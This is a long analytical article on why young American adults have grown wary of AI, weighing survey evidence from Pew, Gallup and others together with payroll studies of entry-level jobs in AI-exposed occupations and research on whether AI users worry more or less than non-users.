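In 2024, adults under 30 were eight points less likely than people aged 50 to 64 to expect job losses, but by 2026 the two groups were equally likely to expect them. If the 2024 survey was about as precise as Pew's later ones, the increases in both groups under 50 are too large to be chance. The five-point rise among people 65 and over is borderline, and the three-point rise among those aged 50 to 64 could easily be chance. A 2026 survey by Gallup and Bentley University also found that more Americans than in past years expected AI to reduce the number of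 US jobs over the next decade, and that opinions of AI's overall effect had worsened, especially among young adults.

Pew asked about jobs nationwide over the next two decades, not about respondents' own jobs. A nurse may expect AI to eliminate many office jobs and still feel secure in their own. Someone else may expect as many jobs as today but fear that they will go to people with different skills. Pew also did not ask how many jobs will disappear, or how soon.

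### Fear for jobs as an explanation

The timing fits the idea that fear for jobs has made young adults warier of AI. Between 2024 and 2026, under-30s had the largest increase in both expected job losses and general concern. People aged 30 to 49 ranked second on both measures, those 65 and older third, and those 50 to 64 last. With only four groups, though, the two rankings would match by chance about one time in 24.

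The rise in the share of under-30s who expect job losses does not easily account for the size of the rise in concern. Suppose that 66% of the under-30s who expect fewer jobs are mainly concerned about AI, compared with 26% of the rest. These figures are invented, but they would produce the 55% that Pew found for all under-30s. If another 12% of under-30s came to expect job losses, concern would rise by 12 × (0.66 − 0.26), or about five points. It actually rose by 16. The other 11 points would have to come from people who became concerned for a different reason, or who already expected job losses and began to take them more seriously.

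Within 2026, age differences in expected job losses also didn't match age differences in other views of AI. People aged 50 to 64 were about as likely as under-30s to expect job losses, but they were the least concerned about AI. At least 25% of them expected fewer jobs without being mainly concerned. People 65 and over were the least likely to expect job losses but had the highest share who were mainly concerned. The 30-to-49 group matched under-30s on jobs but had been clearly less pessimistic in February about AI's effect on society.

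If jobs are the reason young adults stand out, the same forecast must worry them more than it worries older people, which is plausible. A 45-year-old accountant who expects AI to shrink the profession may count on experience and contacts to stay in it, while a 22-year-old still has to get in. Bloomberg reports that people who are well established at work are increasingly positive about AI. Pew's results only partly support this, since concern has fallen among people aged 50 to 64 but not among those aged 30 to 49.

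### What young people expect for themselves

Questions about people's own lives test this idea more directly, and the answers to one of them count against it. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll from early June in which 53% of Americans feared that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, while 37% said they did not worry about this at all. The fear varied little by age, gender or education. However, asking about households may hide an age difference, because a 55-year-old with a secure job could be worried about a 23-year-old who lives at home.

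Polls of only young people cannot show whether they are more afraid than older people, but they give more detail. In the fall 2025 Harvard Youth Poll of 18-to-29-year-olds, 59% saw AI as a threat to their job prospects, according to SAN's *Americans under 30 are facing strain and distrust in institutions*. The poll also found that 44% expected AI to reduce opportunities and 14% expected it to increase them.

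More recently, the research firm Generation Lab polled 1,075 adults aged 18 to 34 for Axios, between July 29 and August 4, 2026. As Axios' *Youth poll* (2026) reports, 27% believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. This sounds like evidence of widespread job losses, but most people know many others. If each respondent had 100 people in mind, and AI had cost a random 0.3% of people their jobs, the share who knew of at least one case would be

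1 − (1 − 0.003)^100 = 26%

The respondents may also have been wrong about the cause. Fortune (2026), discussing a different survey of workers, points out that it is hard for people to know whether AI caused a change in their job. Cyrus Beschloss, the head of Generation Lab, thinks young people are unhappy about nearly everything and that "it's easy to point to one faceless thing as the cause."

The rest of the poll supports that view. Thirty-five percent of respondents said finding a job now would be very difficult, and another 43% said it would be somewhat difficult. Nearly half rated the economy as poor, and 96% were concerned about the cost of rent, groceries, gas or utilities. Yet 71% were at least as comfortable with AI as they had been a year earlier. Young adults can evidently get used to chatbots while growing more worried about AI's effect on the country.

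The latest Harvard Youth Poll also found pessimism that extends well beyond AI. It surveyed 2,024 people from September 30 to October 7, 2026, and The Harvard Crimson's *Democratic Youth Vote Dominates Midterm Predictions, Harvard Poll Finds* (2026) reports mounting economic anxiety and record-low optimism about the country's future. Only 9% of respondents said the country was headed in the right direction, according to Peck and Talev (2026), in *Young Americans are losing faith in the future — and Trump*. Harvard Institute of Politics' *Harvard Youth Poll* (2025) put the figure at 13% a year earlier, down from a peak of 26% in March 2021. Respondents were slightly more likely to expect to be worse off than their parents than better off.

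Young adults grew more pessimistic about the country's direction over roughly the same years that they grew more wary of AI. Their wariness could be part of a broader pessimism, which would help explain why their concern about AI rose more than the change in expected job losses seems to justify. Wariness of AI and pessimism about the country are hard to separate, because people who think AI will take their jobs have a reason to feel both.

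In spring 2026, the Associated Press reported on graduates' hostility to AI at college commencements. McClain and Park link to that report as an example of young adults' skepticism making headlines. In April, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had described young adults as frightened and even angry about AI, and unnerved by a tough job market for college graduates. The commencement scenes do not show how common the hostility is, but graduates have the most immediate reason to care about entry-level jobs because they are about to look for work.

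### Payroll evidence on entry-level jobs

The best-known evidence that AI is hurting young workers comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) is an update of a study the three researchers first released in August 2025. They followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorted occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI.

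Their main measure of exposure estimates how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could help people do in half the time or less. It does not measure whether employers use AI. Software developers and customer service representatives are in the most exposed group, while home health aides are among the least exposed.

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

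About half of the 19% gap comes from growth in less exposed occupations, and total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 1.9%, so the figure does not mean that AI put 19% of young workers out of a job. Firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs but did not start dismissing more of them, and the rate at which young workers left those jobs went down. Less hiring would be especially hard on graduates, who have no job to keep.

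Young workers' employment also seems to depend on how people in their occupation use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on conversations with the chatbot Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where they mostly work with it. Employment of the youngest workers fell where people handed tasks over, and this link weakened steadily with age. Employment was flat or rising where people mostly worked with AI.

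More recent figures show the same pattern. In *Canaries Dashboard*, a monthly update from ADP and Stanford, Richardson reports that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs was 3% lower in July 2026 than a year earlier. The decline began in October 2023 and had continued for 34 consecutive months. Across all ages, employment in these jobs was up 0.1%.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, updated on October 21, also breaks down employment among the youngest workers by gender. Over the past year, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI shrank by 5.4% among young women and 3.1% among young men. But it shrank by 3.6% among young women in the least exposed occupations, where AI is an unlikely cause.

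### Interest rates, remote work and education

Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, so something other than AI could have caused the gap. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Remote work may have made employers less willing to train beginners. Because exposed jobs tend to require a degree, anything that hurts the job market for graduates would look like an effect of AI.

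Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in other respects. The table shows their estimates of how far employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell behind their employment in the least exposed fifth. The estimates use firms with records going back to 2018, and the margins of error come from the published standard errors.

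| What the comparison takes into account | Shortfall (points) | Margin of error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing else | 18 | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 | ±8 |
| Remote work | 15 | ±9 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9 | ±10 |
| All three | 8 | ±11 |

In January 2026 the Economic Innovation Group, a research organization, published a critique by Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet that raised interest rates as an alternative explanation for the payroll study's findings (Economic Innovation Group, 2026). Accounting for interest rates makes almost no difference to those findings, and the jobs most sensitive to rates, such as construction jobs, tend to be less exposed to AI. But this test is not conclusive, because the measure of sensitivity comes from data before 2020 and does not distinguish young workers from older ones.

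Remote work also explains little in the payroll data. Young workers lost ground even in exposed jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. But Lambert and Schindler, who used online professional profiles and job postings instead of payrolls, found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the difference in data explains the conflicting results.

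Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the estimated shortfall and leaves it small enough to be due to chance. The market for young graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may do best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the comparison removes part of AI's own effect. The payroll data are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

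The timing raises another doubt. Employment of young workers in exposed jobs boomed during the pandemic and was already falling before ChatGPT. By November 2022 it had returned to its usual level relative to other jobs, so the later fall was more than a correction. Still, in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that when they allowed for changes in each firm's overall employment, the decline became statistically clear only in 2024. They attribute the earlier decline at least partly to other causes. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the August revision, they say that estimates that allow for firms' overall hiring have become more sensitive to how they set up the analysis.

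### Studies that find smaller effects or other causes

Some research finds no sign of large job losses from AI. Brookings and the Budget Lab at Yale found that the mix of occupations across the US stayed broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. This is compatible with the payroll study, which also found no widespread job losses. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, so even a large change among them hardly affects the total.

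National data cast more doubt on the payroll finding. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell only two points behind the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 points in the payroll data. The two-point difference could be chance. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, but not on education, health and public administration. Recent changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may account for some of the difference. Large firms are also overrepresented among the ADP clients in the study, and young people who would once have joined those firms may be finding work at smaller ones.

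*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses government employment records to compare the recent period with two earlier recessions. It measures how far employment in exposed industries fell behind other industries among workers aged 22 to 24, then subtracts the same difference for workers aged 35 to 44. By this measure, young workers had lost about 16% by the end of 2025. Chatbots could not have caused the losses in the earlier periods, which were about 15% after the 2001 recession and 18% after the 2008–2009 recession.

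This makes a weak job market a strong alternative explanation to AI. When employers stop hiring, people who haven't yet been hired suffer first. In the two earlier episodes, however, exposed industries also cut older workers, while this time their employment of older workers appears to have held steady. The recent loss is also outside the usual range for periods without a downturn. Meng and Chen conclude that the data are consistent with fewer openings for young people but cannot show that AI is the cause.

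They also used a national household survey that runs to September 2026, which showed a loss of about 12%. When they gave equal weight to every combination of occupation, state and month, the loss shrank to 2%, which could be due to chance. They note that a Danish study of firms that adopted AI found no decline in early-career employment specific to those firms. By contrast, a working paper by Magnus Lodefalk and three colleagues found little effect on the total number of jobs but slower hiring of the youngest workers, especially in exposed occupations, according to ProMarket.

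The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* questions whether research should focus on graduates. Unemployment has risen more among recent graduates than among young people without degrees, but partly because many of those without degrees have stopped looking for work and no longer count as unemployed. The share of 22-to-25-year-olds with a job has fallen in both groups, slightly more among those without degrees. Customer service and data entry, two AI-exposed jobs that don't require a degree, employed only about 3% of young workers before ChatGPT. AI is therefore unlikely to be the main reason so many young people are struggling to find work, though it could still be reducing openings in some occupations.

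AI might also make it harder for graduates to find a first job by discouraging hiring, even if it doesn't do anyone's work. Economic Innovation Group's *Smells Like Teen Unemployment* argues that employers may put off hiring because they don't know what AI will be able to do, or because of other economic uncertainty.

### Being at the start of a career

Fear of AI can shape young adults' opinions even if they are wrong about its effect on jobs. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) notes that fewer people lose their jobs to AI than the public believes, and attributes part of the pessimism to alarming headlines. People of every age see those headlines, but young adults read them while facing a worse job market than older adults, whether or not AI is the cause.

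In the payroll study, the difference between the most and least exposed occupations was 18 points for workers aged 22 to 25. It was five points for those aged 26 to 30, which is within the margin of error, and three points or less in either direction for every group over 30. Employment of 35-to-49-year-olds in the two most exposed groups of occupations grew by about 10%. So a 40-year-old could expect AI to reduce jobs nationwide while seeing no sign of it among colleagues of the same age. This fits Pew's finding that 30-to-49-year-olds share young adults' forecast for jobs but are less pessimistic about society.

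This explanation fits some other results less well. The workers with the clearest job losses span only four of the 12 years in Pew's youngest age group. Fear for their own careers also cannot explain why people 65 and over, most of whom have retired, are so concerned.

Comparing under-30s with one another would better test whether career worries explain their wariness. If they do, wariness should be strongest among those in or hoping to enter occupations exposed to AI. It should probably also be stronger among women than men, because 65% of women in the payroll sample worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations, compared with about 51% of men. McClain and Park do not break down their results for under-30s by occupation or gender.

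## Whether the people who use AI most are the ones who worry

Young Americans who use AI every day are much less likely to feel anxious or angry about it than those who never use it. Pew's results by age seem to suggest the opposite, because adults under 30 use chatbots more than people over 50 and are more likely to expect harm from AI. Only surveys that compare users with non-users within an age group can show which of them worry more.

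### The puzzle as an argument

*The kids are right about AI* (Abrams, 2026), a newspaper opinion piece, describes young people as both the heaviest users of AI and the most opposed to it. From this description of an age group, a reader could easily infer that the individuals who use AI the most must be wary of it.

Pew's figures by age don't show whether the people who use AI most are the ones who worry. People aged 30 to 49 use chatbots about as much as under-30s do, and people 65 and over are at least as likely as under-30s to be more concerned than excited about AI. Even if under-30s used AI most and worried most, the ones who worry could be mostly the ones who avoid it. Drawing conclusions about individuals from figures for groups is a mistake statisticians call the ecological fallacy.

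The age-group figures in Pew's February survey give only a wide range for the share of young chatbot users who expected AI to harm society. Among under-30s, 66% used chatbots and 48% expected harm. These shares add up to 114%, so at least 14% of the group must have done both. At most 48% did both, if everyone who expected harm was also a user. Dividing these limits by 66% shows that between 21% and 73% of young users expected harm.

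Each possible figure for users implies one for non-users, because the two must average out to 48%:

0.66 × (share of users expecting harm) + 0.34 × (share of non-users expecting harm) = 48%

| If this share of young users expects harm | then this share of young non-users does |
| --- | --- |
| 21% | 100% |
| 40% | 64% |
| 48% | 48% |
| 60% | 25% |
| 73% | 0% |

In the top row, every non-user is pessimistic and most users are not. In the bottom row, all the pessimists are users. Pew's percentages for the age group fit both rows equally well.

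The figures don't show how many of the heaviest users expected harm. Among under-30s, 31% used chatbots daily and 48% expected harm, so anywhere from none to all of the daily users could have expected harm.

Pew asked the same people both questions, so its data could narrow this range. But Gottfried and colleagues don't break down the predictions by chatbot use. The closest substitute in their breakdowns, which also cover gender, race, age, income and party, is how much people had heard about AI. Among adults who had heard a lot, 29% expected AI to be good for them personally, compared with 17% of those who had heard a little. In both groups, 31% expected it to be bad for them.

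### Race, income and gender

In the same February survey, other groups that use chatbots a lot were mostly not pessimistic, which suggests that heavy use does not in itself make people wary.

| Group | Use chatbots | Expect harm to society | Expect benefit to society | Expect harm to themselves | Expect benefit to themselves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asian adults | 70% | 24% | 30% | 20% | 41% |
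| Black adults | 49% | 35% | 15% | 26% | 20% |
| Hispanic adults | 49% | 36% | 18% | 26% | 23% |
| White adults | 46% | 43% | 15% | 33% | 21% |
| Upper income | 66% | 33% | 23% | 24% | 34% |
| Middle income | 49% | 42% | 16% | 32% | 22% |
| Lower income | 41% | 40% | 14% | 32% | 17% |
| Men | 50% | 36% | 22% | 27% | 29% |
| Women | 47% | 43% | 11% | 33% | 17% |
| Adults under 30 | 66% | 48% | 14% | 37% | 20% |

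Asian adults use chatbots more than any other group in the table, with about half using them daily, and they are also the most hopeful. Gottfried and colleagues found that Asian adults still stood out after accounting for gender, age, income and education. The figures cover only English-speaking Asian adults and have a margin of error of 5.6 points, but the 19-point gap between Asian and White adults in expecting harm to society is far larger than chance would produce.

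Upper-income adults make the most useful comparison with under-30s, because the same share of each group uses chatbots. Yet upper-income adults were 15 points less likely than under-30s to expect AI to harm society. They were also less likely than lower-income adults to expect harm, and this gap widens when people who were not sure are excluded, because they made up 19% of lower-income adults but only 8% of upper-income adults. Among people who gave a view, about 49% of the lower-income group and 36% of the upper-income group expected harm.

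In 2024 men were 11 points more likely than women to have used a chatbot. Women are now about as likely as men to use one, but they are less hopeful about AI and remain more negative about it. They are also less likely to use chatbots daily (20%, compared with 27% of men).

These comparisons don't show that using AI makes people optimistic. Concluding that would be the same fallacy in reverse, and the result would depend on which groups were compared. From the oldest age group to the youngest, chatbot use rises by 43 points and the share expecting harm to society rises by 13, or about 0.3 points for each point of use. Extending that line to a group in which everyone uses chatbots and another in which nobody does would imply that users are 30 points more likely than non-users to expect harm. From the lowest income group to the highest, use rises by 25 points and the share expecting harm falls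 by seven, so the same method would imply that users are 28 points less likely to expect harm.

Both estimates describe the same American adults in the same week, so they can't both be right. Age and income groups differ in many ways besides how much they use chatbots, and those differences can easily outweigh any effect of use.

*Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports on a 37-country Gallup study, which found that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future. Gallup called this the "Paradox of the Worried West". Within the United States, however, wealthier people use chatbots more and fear AI less, so the pattern across countries is a poor guide to what individual users think.

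### Users and non-users in Generation Z

Gallup has directly compared young people who use AI with those who don't. It surveyed members of Generation Z, people born from 1997 to 2012, in 2025 and 2026 with the Walton Family Foundation and the investment firm GSV Ventures. *How American Youth View and Use Artificial Intelligence* covers the first survey, of 3,465 people aged 13 to 28, which ran from March 6 to 13, 2025. The second survey, of 1,572 people aged 14 to 29, began on February 24, 2026, the day after Pew's February survey ended. Gallup drew the adults from a panel it recruits at random and reached most of the teenagers through parents on that panel. The margin of error for the whole sample was 2.4 percentage points in 2025 and 3.6 in 2026.

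In 2026, 22% of respondents used AI daily, 59% used it less often and 19% never used it. Gallup asked whether AI made them feel each of five emotions, and the table shows the shares who agreed. The middle column is approximate because it comes from subtracting daily users and non-users from the total.

| AI makes me feel | Daily users | Less frequent users | Never use AI | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
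| Curious | 69% | 48% | 28% | 49% |
| Excited | 44% | 20% | 4% | 22% |
| Hopeful | 38% | 16% | 2% | 18% |
| Anxious | 28% | 41% | 60% | 42% |
| Angry | 18% | 27% | 59% | 31% |

People who use AI more are more likely to report positive feelings and less likely to report negative ones. The gaps between daily users and non-users in the table are 32 points for anxiety and 41 points for anger. Chance can't explain gaps this large, since the margin of error is about 11 points if weighting affects each group's precision equally. Daily users made up 22% of the sample but about 15% of those who felt anxious and 13% of those who felt angry.

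Most young people who are anxious about AI still use it. About four in five members of Generation Z use AI at least occasionally, and roughly 38% of these users are anxious about it. Users are less likely to be anxious than non-users, but there are so many more of them that anxious users outnumber anxious non-users by almost three to one.

Age, gender and race probably explain some of the difference between users and non-users. In 2025, women, adults and White respondents used AI less and were more often anxious than excited, while men, schoolchildren, and Asian and Black respondents used it more and were more often excited. Gallup doesn't report whether the gap between users and non-users remains among people of the same age, gender and race.

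The age pattern within Gen Z also differs from the one in Pew's surveys of adults. In 2026, 56% of schoolchildren used AI at least weekly, compared with 48% of those who had left school. According to Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026), the oldest members of the generation are the angriest. Gallup researcher Zach Hrynowski suggests that worse prospects for entry-level workers may explain the anger.

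### How Gallup's and Pew's results fit together

AI users can be less worried than non-users even if young adults, most of whom use AI, are more worried than older people. This can happen if young people are more pessimistic than older people who use AI just as much.

Suppose that in every age group, chatbot users were 20 points less likely than non-users to expect AI to harm society. That figure is invented, but it allows a calculation from Pew's totals:

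| Expect harm to society | Chatbot users | Non-users | Whole group (Pew) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ages 18–29 | 41% | 61% | 48% |
| 65 and over | 20% | 40% | 35% |

On this assumption, under-30s would be about 22 points more pessimistic than people 65 and over with the same AI habits. The published gap between the age groups is only 13 points, which would be because more young people use AI and users are less pessimistic. The question would then be why young people are so pessimistic even though they use AI so much.

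The difference between users and non-users may vary with age. A 20-year-old who doesn't use chatbots is more likely to have chosen not to than a 75-year-old, who may never have heard of them. The gap may also differ in size between Gallup's data and Pew's, because Gallup asked how AI makes people feel, while Pew asked what AI will do to society over 20 years.

### Falling enthusiasm among daily users

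Young people became less enthusiastic about AI between the 2025 and 2026 surveys, including those who use it every day. The share of all respondents who felt excited fell from 36% to 22%, and the share who felt hopeful fell from 27% to 18%. Anger rose from 22% to 31%, while anxiety barely changed. Among daily users, excitement fell by 18 points, from about 62% to 44%, and hope fell by 11 points, from about 49% to 38%. The margin of error on these changes is roughly nine points, so the fall in excitement is clear and the fall in hope is probably real.

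It is less clear whether daily users became angrier. In Route Fifty's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026), Hrynowski says they did, but Gallup's own report describes their anger and anxiety as statistically similar to the year before. Their anger may have risen by too little for the survey to confirm, since the 2026 sample contained only about 350 daily users. Even a seven-point rise among them would account for less than two points of the nine-point rise in the whole generation, so most of the new anger must have come from people who used AI less often or not at all.

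The daily users of 2026 were also not necessarily the same people as in 2025. Daily users grew from 19% to 22% of the generation, and the newcomers may have been less keen than people who took up AI early. That could explain part of the fall in excitement, but not all of it. If every daily user from 2025 had continued and stayed equally excited, and no newcomer had been excited, about 54% of daily users would have been excited in 2026, but only 44% were. Either people who used AI every day lost some of their excitement, or many enthusiasts stopped using it daily and less excited people replaced them.

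More use can't have caused the change, because the generation's use of AI was statistically the same in both years. Work may be part of the reason. The share of employed respondents who thought the risks of AI in the workforce outweighed the benefits rose from 37% to 48%. News coverage could also have contributed, though *The next media fueled moral technology panic* casts some doubt on this. It combined repeated surveys in the Netherlands with an analysis of Dutch news about ChatGPT and found that exposure to the news did not change how people saw ChatGPT's impact on society.

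### Whether familiarity makes people comfortable

Users may be more positive because using AI has reassured them, or because people who already like AI are more willing to use it. Gallup's comparison of users with non-users is consistent with both explanations. If the first is right, people should become more positive after they start using AI.

The reasons non-users give support the reverse explanation. Distrust seems to keep at least some people away from chatbots, and they then appear in surveys as worried non-users. In Pew's February survey, 79% of people who didn't use chatbots cited concern about their personal information, and 76% said they didn't trust chatbots' information to be accurate, according to Gizmodo. Even more, 83%, cited lack of interest, while only 55% said they didn't know how to use chatbots. About seven in ten non-users thought they were unlikely to start within a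 year, including 40% who thought it not at all likely.

*Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) compared people from a 2023 survey with similar people from a 2024 survey, matching them on age, gender, education and occupation. Its findings are consistent with the idea that optimism about AI's effect on society leads people to use generative AI more. But the two surveys questioned different people, so the study could not track how any one person's views changed, and the paper does not present the result as proof of cause and effect.

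Workers who have tried AI report better results than others expect. RealClearPolling's *AI Use Surges at Work, Yet Worries Over AI’s Impact Grow* describes a 2025 poll in which 68% of employees who had used AI to interact with customers said it had a positive effect. Among employees who hadn't used it this way, 13% thought it would. Some non-users may be too pessimistic. But employers probably introduced AI first where it was most likely to work, so non-users may also have been right about their own jobs.

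Students report that their opinions have changed in both directions. *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025) asked computing students whether their view of generative AI had changed, and 318 gave a clear answer. Among those at college or university, about half said it had. Some had become more positive, including one who first thought the technology was useless but found it more helpful as it improved. Another student was worried by the same improvement because it "makes me feel like I'm studying in a risky field."

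That student's remark suggests a limit to the familiarity explanation. Finding that a chatbot works well may reassure people about using it, but it can also make them worry more about what AI will do to their careers.

### Whether experience reveals faults

People may instead grow wary of AI because they use it enough to see its flaws. In that case, the heaviest users should be the most critical.

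Many users see faults in how they use AI. In Rainie and Anderson's May 2026 survey, 51% of people who used large language models said they felt lazy or felt they were taking shortcuts at least some of the time. In addition, 39% thought they were becoming too dependent on the models for answers, 39% sometimes felt they were cheating, and 22% had felt manipulated. Most people also described their experiences positively, for instance because AI had helped them learn something new.

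Daily users in Generation Z also had doubts, but fewer than their peers. In 2025, 43% of daily users told Gallup that AI would hurt their ability to think carefully about information, compared with 49% of all respondents. A third of daily users thought it would help, compared with 22% overall. Daily users were also more likely than average to say AI would help them find accurate information and come up with ideas. Heavy use may show people the benefits of AI as well as its faults, or the people who notice the most faults may stop using it every day.

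Generation Z's opinions of AI's usefulness did worsen over the following year. The share who thought AI could help them work faster fell from 66% to 56%, and the share who thought it would help them come up with new ideas fell from 42% to 31%. Use stayed level, so people may have been learning from experience they already had. But Gallup doesn't break down these changes by how often people use AI, so the results don't show whether the most experienced users changed their minds the most.

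*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) compares people's AI literacy, measured by a test of facts about AI, with their receptivity, or willingness to use it. The researchers mostly found that people who knew less about AI were more willing to use it, the reverse of what most people expect. The test measured knowledge of AI, which is not the same as how much someone has used it.

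In one of their studies, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test and then said how much of four writing assignments they would leave to a chatbot. The scale ran from 1 (would not use it) to 5 (would submit its work unchanged). Students who answered ten more questions correctly scored about half a point lower on this scale. In another study, 401 adults reported how often they had used five kinds of AI tools in the previous six months. Those who knew less had used the tools more often, even after the researchers accounted for general knowledge, gender, interest in new technology and desire for independence.

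Tully and colleagues attribute this to a sense of magic. People who don't know how a program can write a poem or judge a joke are more likely to find it awe-inspiring, which makes them keener to use it. But for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, such as calculation, people who knew more about AI were more willing to use it.

These results support part of the idea that experience reveals faults, since people who understand AI better find it less magical. But they don't support the idea that heavy users are wary because they understand it. In a study of 1,000 adults, people with lower test scores were more afraid of what AI would do to humanity and thought AI less capable, yet they were slightly more willing to use it. Knowing little about AI can apparently make a person both keener to use it and more afraid of it, which is the combination described in the puzzle about young adults.

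It is still unlikely to explain the difference between age groups. Among the 401 adults, test scores had no clear relationship with age, and on their own they accounted for only about 7% of the variation in how much people used AI. The participants were also paid online survey takers, who may know more about technology than the general public.

### Using AI without liking it

People may also use AI despite disliking it, because others use it or because they expect to need it. Many users would then be unhappy, and use could stay steady while opinions got worse.

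Gallup's surveys show that some members of Generation Z use AI despite having only negative feelings about it. In 2025, 30% of the generation had only negative feelings, meaning anxiety or anger without excitement or hope, and another 17% had both negative and positive feelings. Only 21% never used AI, so even if all of those non-users had only negative feelings, 9% of the generation used AI and had only negative feelings too. The true figure must be higher, because only 55% of non-users said AI made them anxious and 10% said it made them excited.

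AI use stayed level in 2026 while excitement about AI fell sharply, as one would expect if many people use it for reasons other than enthusiasm. The share of schoolchildren who expected to need AI skills for college or other education after high school rose from 47% to 52%, and 48% expected to need them in their careers. Students who expect to need these skills may keep practicing with AI however they feel about it.

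But reluctance doesn't seem typical of the heaviest users. Among daily users, 44% were excited by AI in 2026 and 28% were anxious. Less frequent users were about twice as likely to be anxious as excited, so reluctant use is probably more common among them. Being made to use AI doesn't always make people dislike it, as the computing students in Auckland showed.

### Studies that follow the same people

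The three explanations could each be true of different people. To tell them apart, researchers would have to survey the same people before and after they start using AI or increase their use. Gallup doesn't report doing this in its surveys of Generation Z, although some members of its panel may have answered in both years.

Some studies follow users over time but don't measure their concern about AI. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) surveyed employees of a state transportation department before they received Microsoft's Copilot and again in the eighth week of using it. The questions covered how useful and easy to use the employees found Copilot, and whether they trusted it and intended to use it. An employee could change their mind on all of these without changing their view of what AI will do to society.

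*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) came closer to testing the effect of use itself. In the summer of 2024, researchers assigned 89 adults to talk to a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day about subjects such as stress and personal struggles. Another 60 used AI as they normally would. After five weeks, the people assigned to daily use felt more attached to the chatbot, were more satisfied with it, and saw it as more empathetic. Neither group reported becoming more dependent on AI. This supports the idea that familiarity makes people comfortable, at least with a particular chatbot over a short time.

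A year later, Suh, Hadley and Saha questioned 114 of the same people again for *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) to learn who had developed problematic use, meaning use that a person finds hard to control and that interferes with the rest of their life. People with stronger motives for using AI a year earlier, whether for escape, company, entertainment or practical help, reported more of these problems.

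Using AI to manage feelings or get through difficulties explained more of the link between people's earlier motives and their later problems than frequent use did. Measuring only how often people use AI may therefore miss much of what shapes their experience of it.

The participants had all volunteered for a study of chatbots, and most of those who returned had spent five weeks using one on the researchers' instructions, so they may not resemble ordinary users. Problematic use also differs from wariness, since a person can find it hard to stop using a chatbot without expecting AI to harm society. These results therefore don't show whether using AI makes people more or less worried about its effects.
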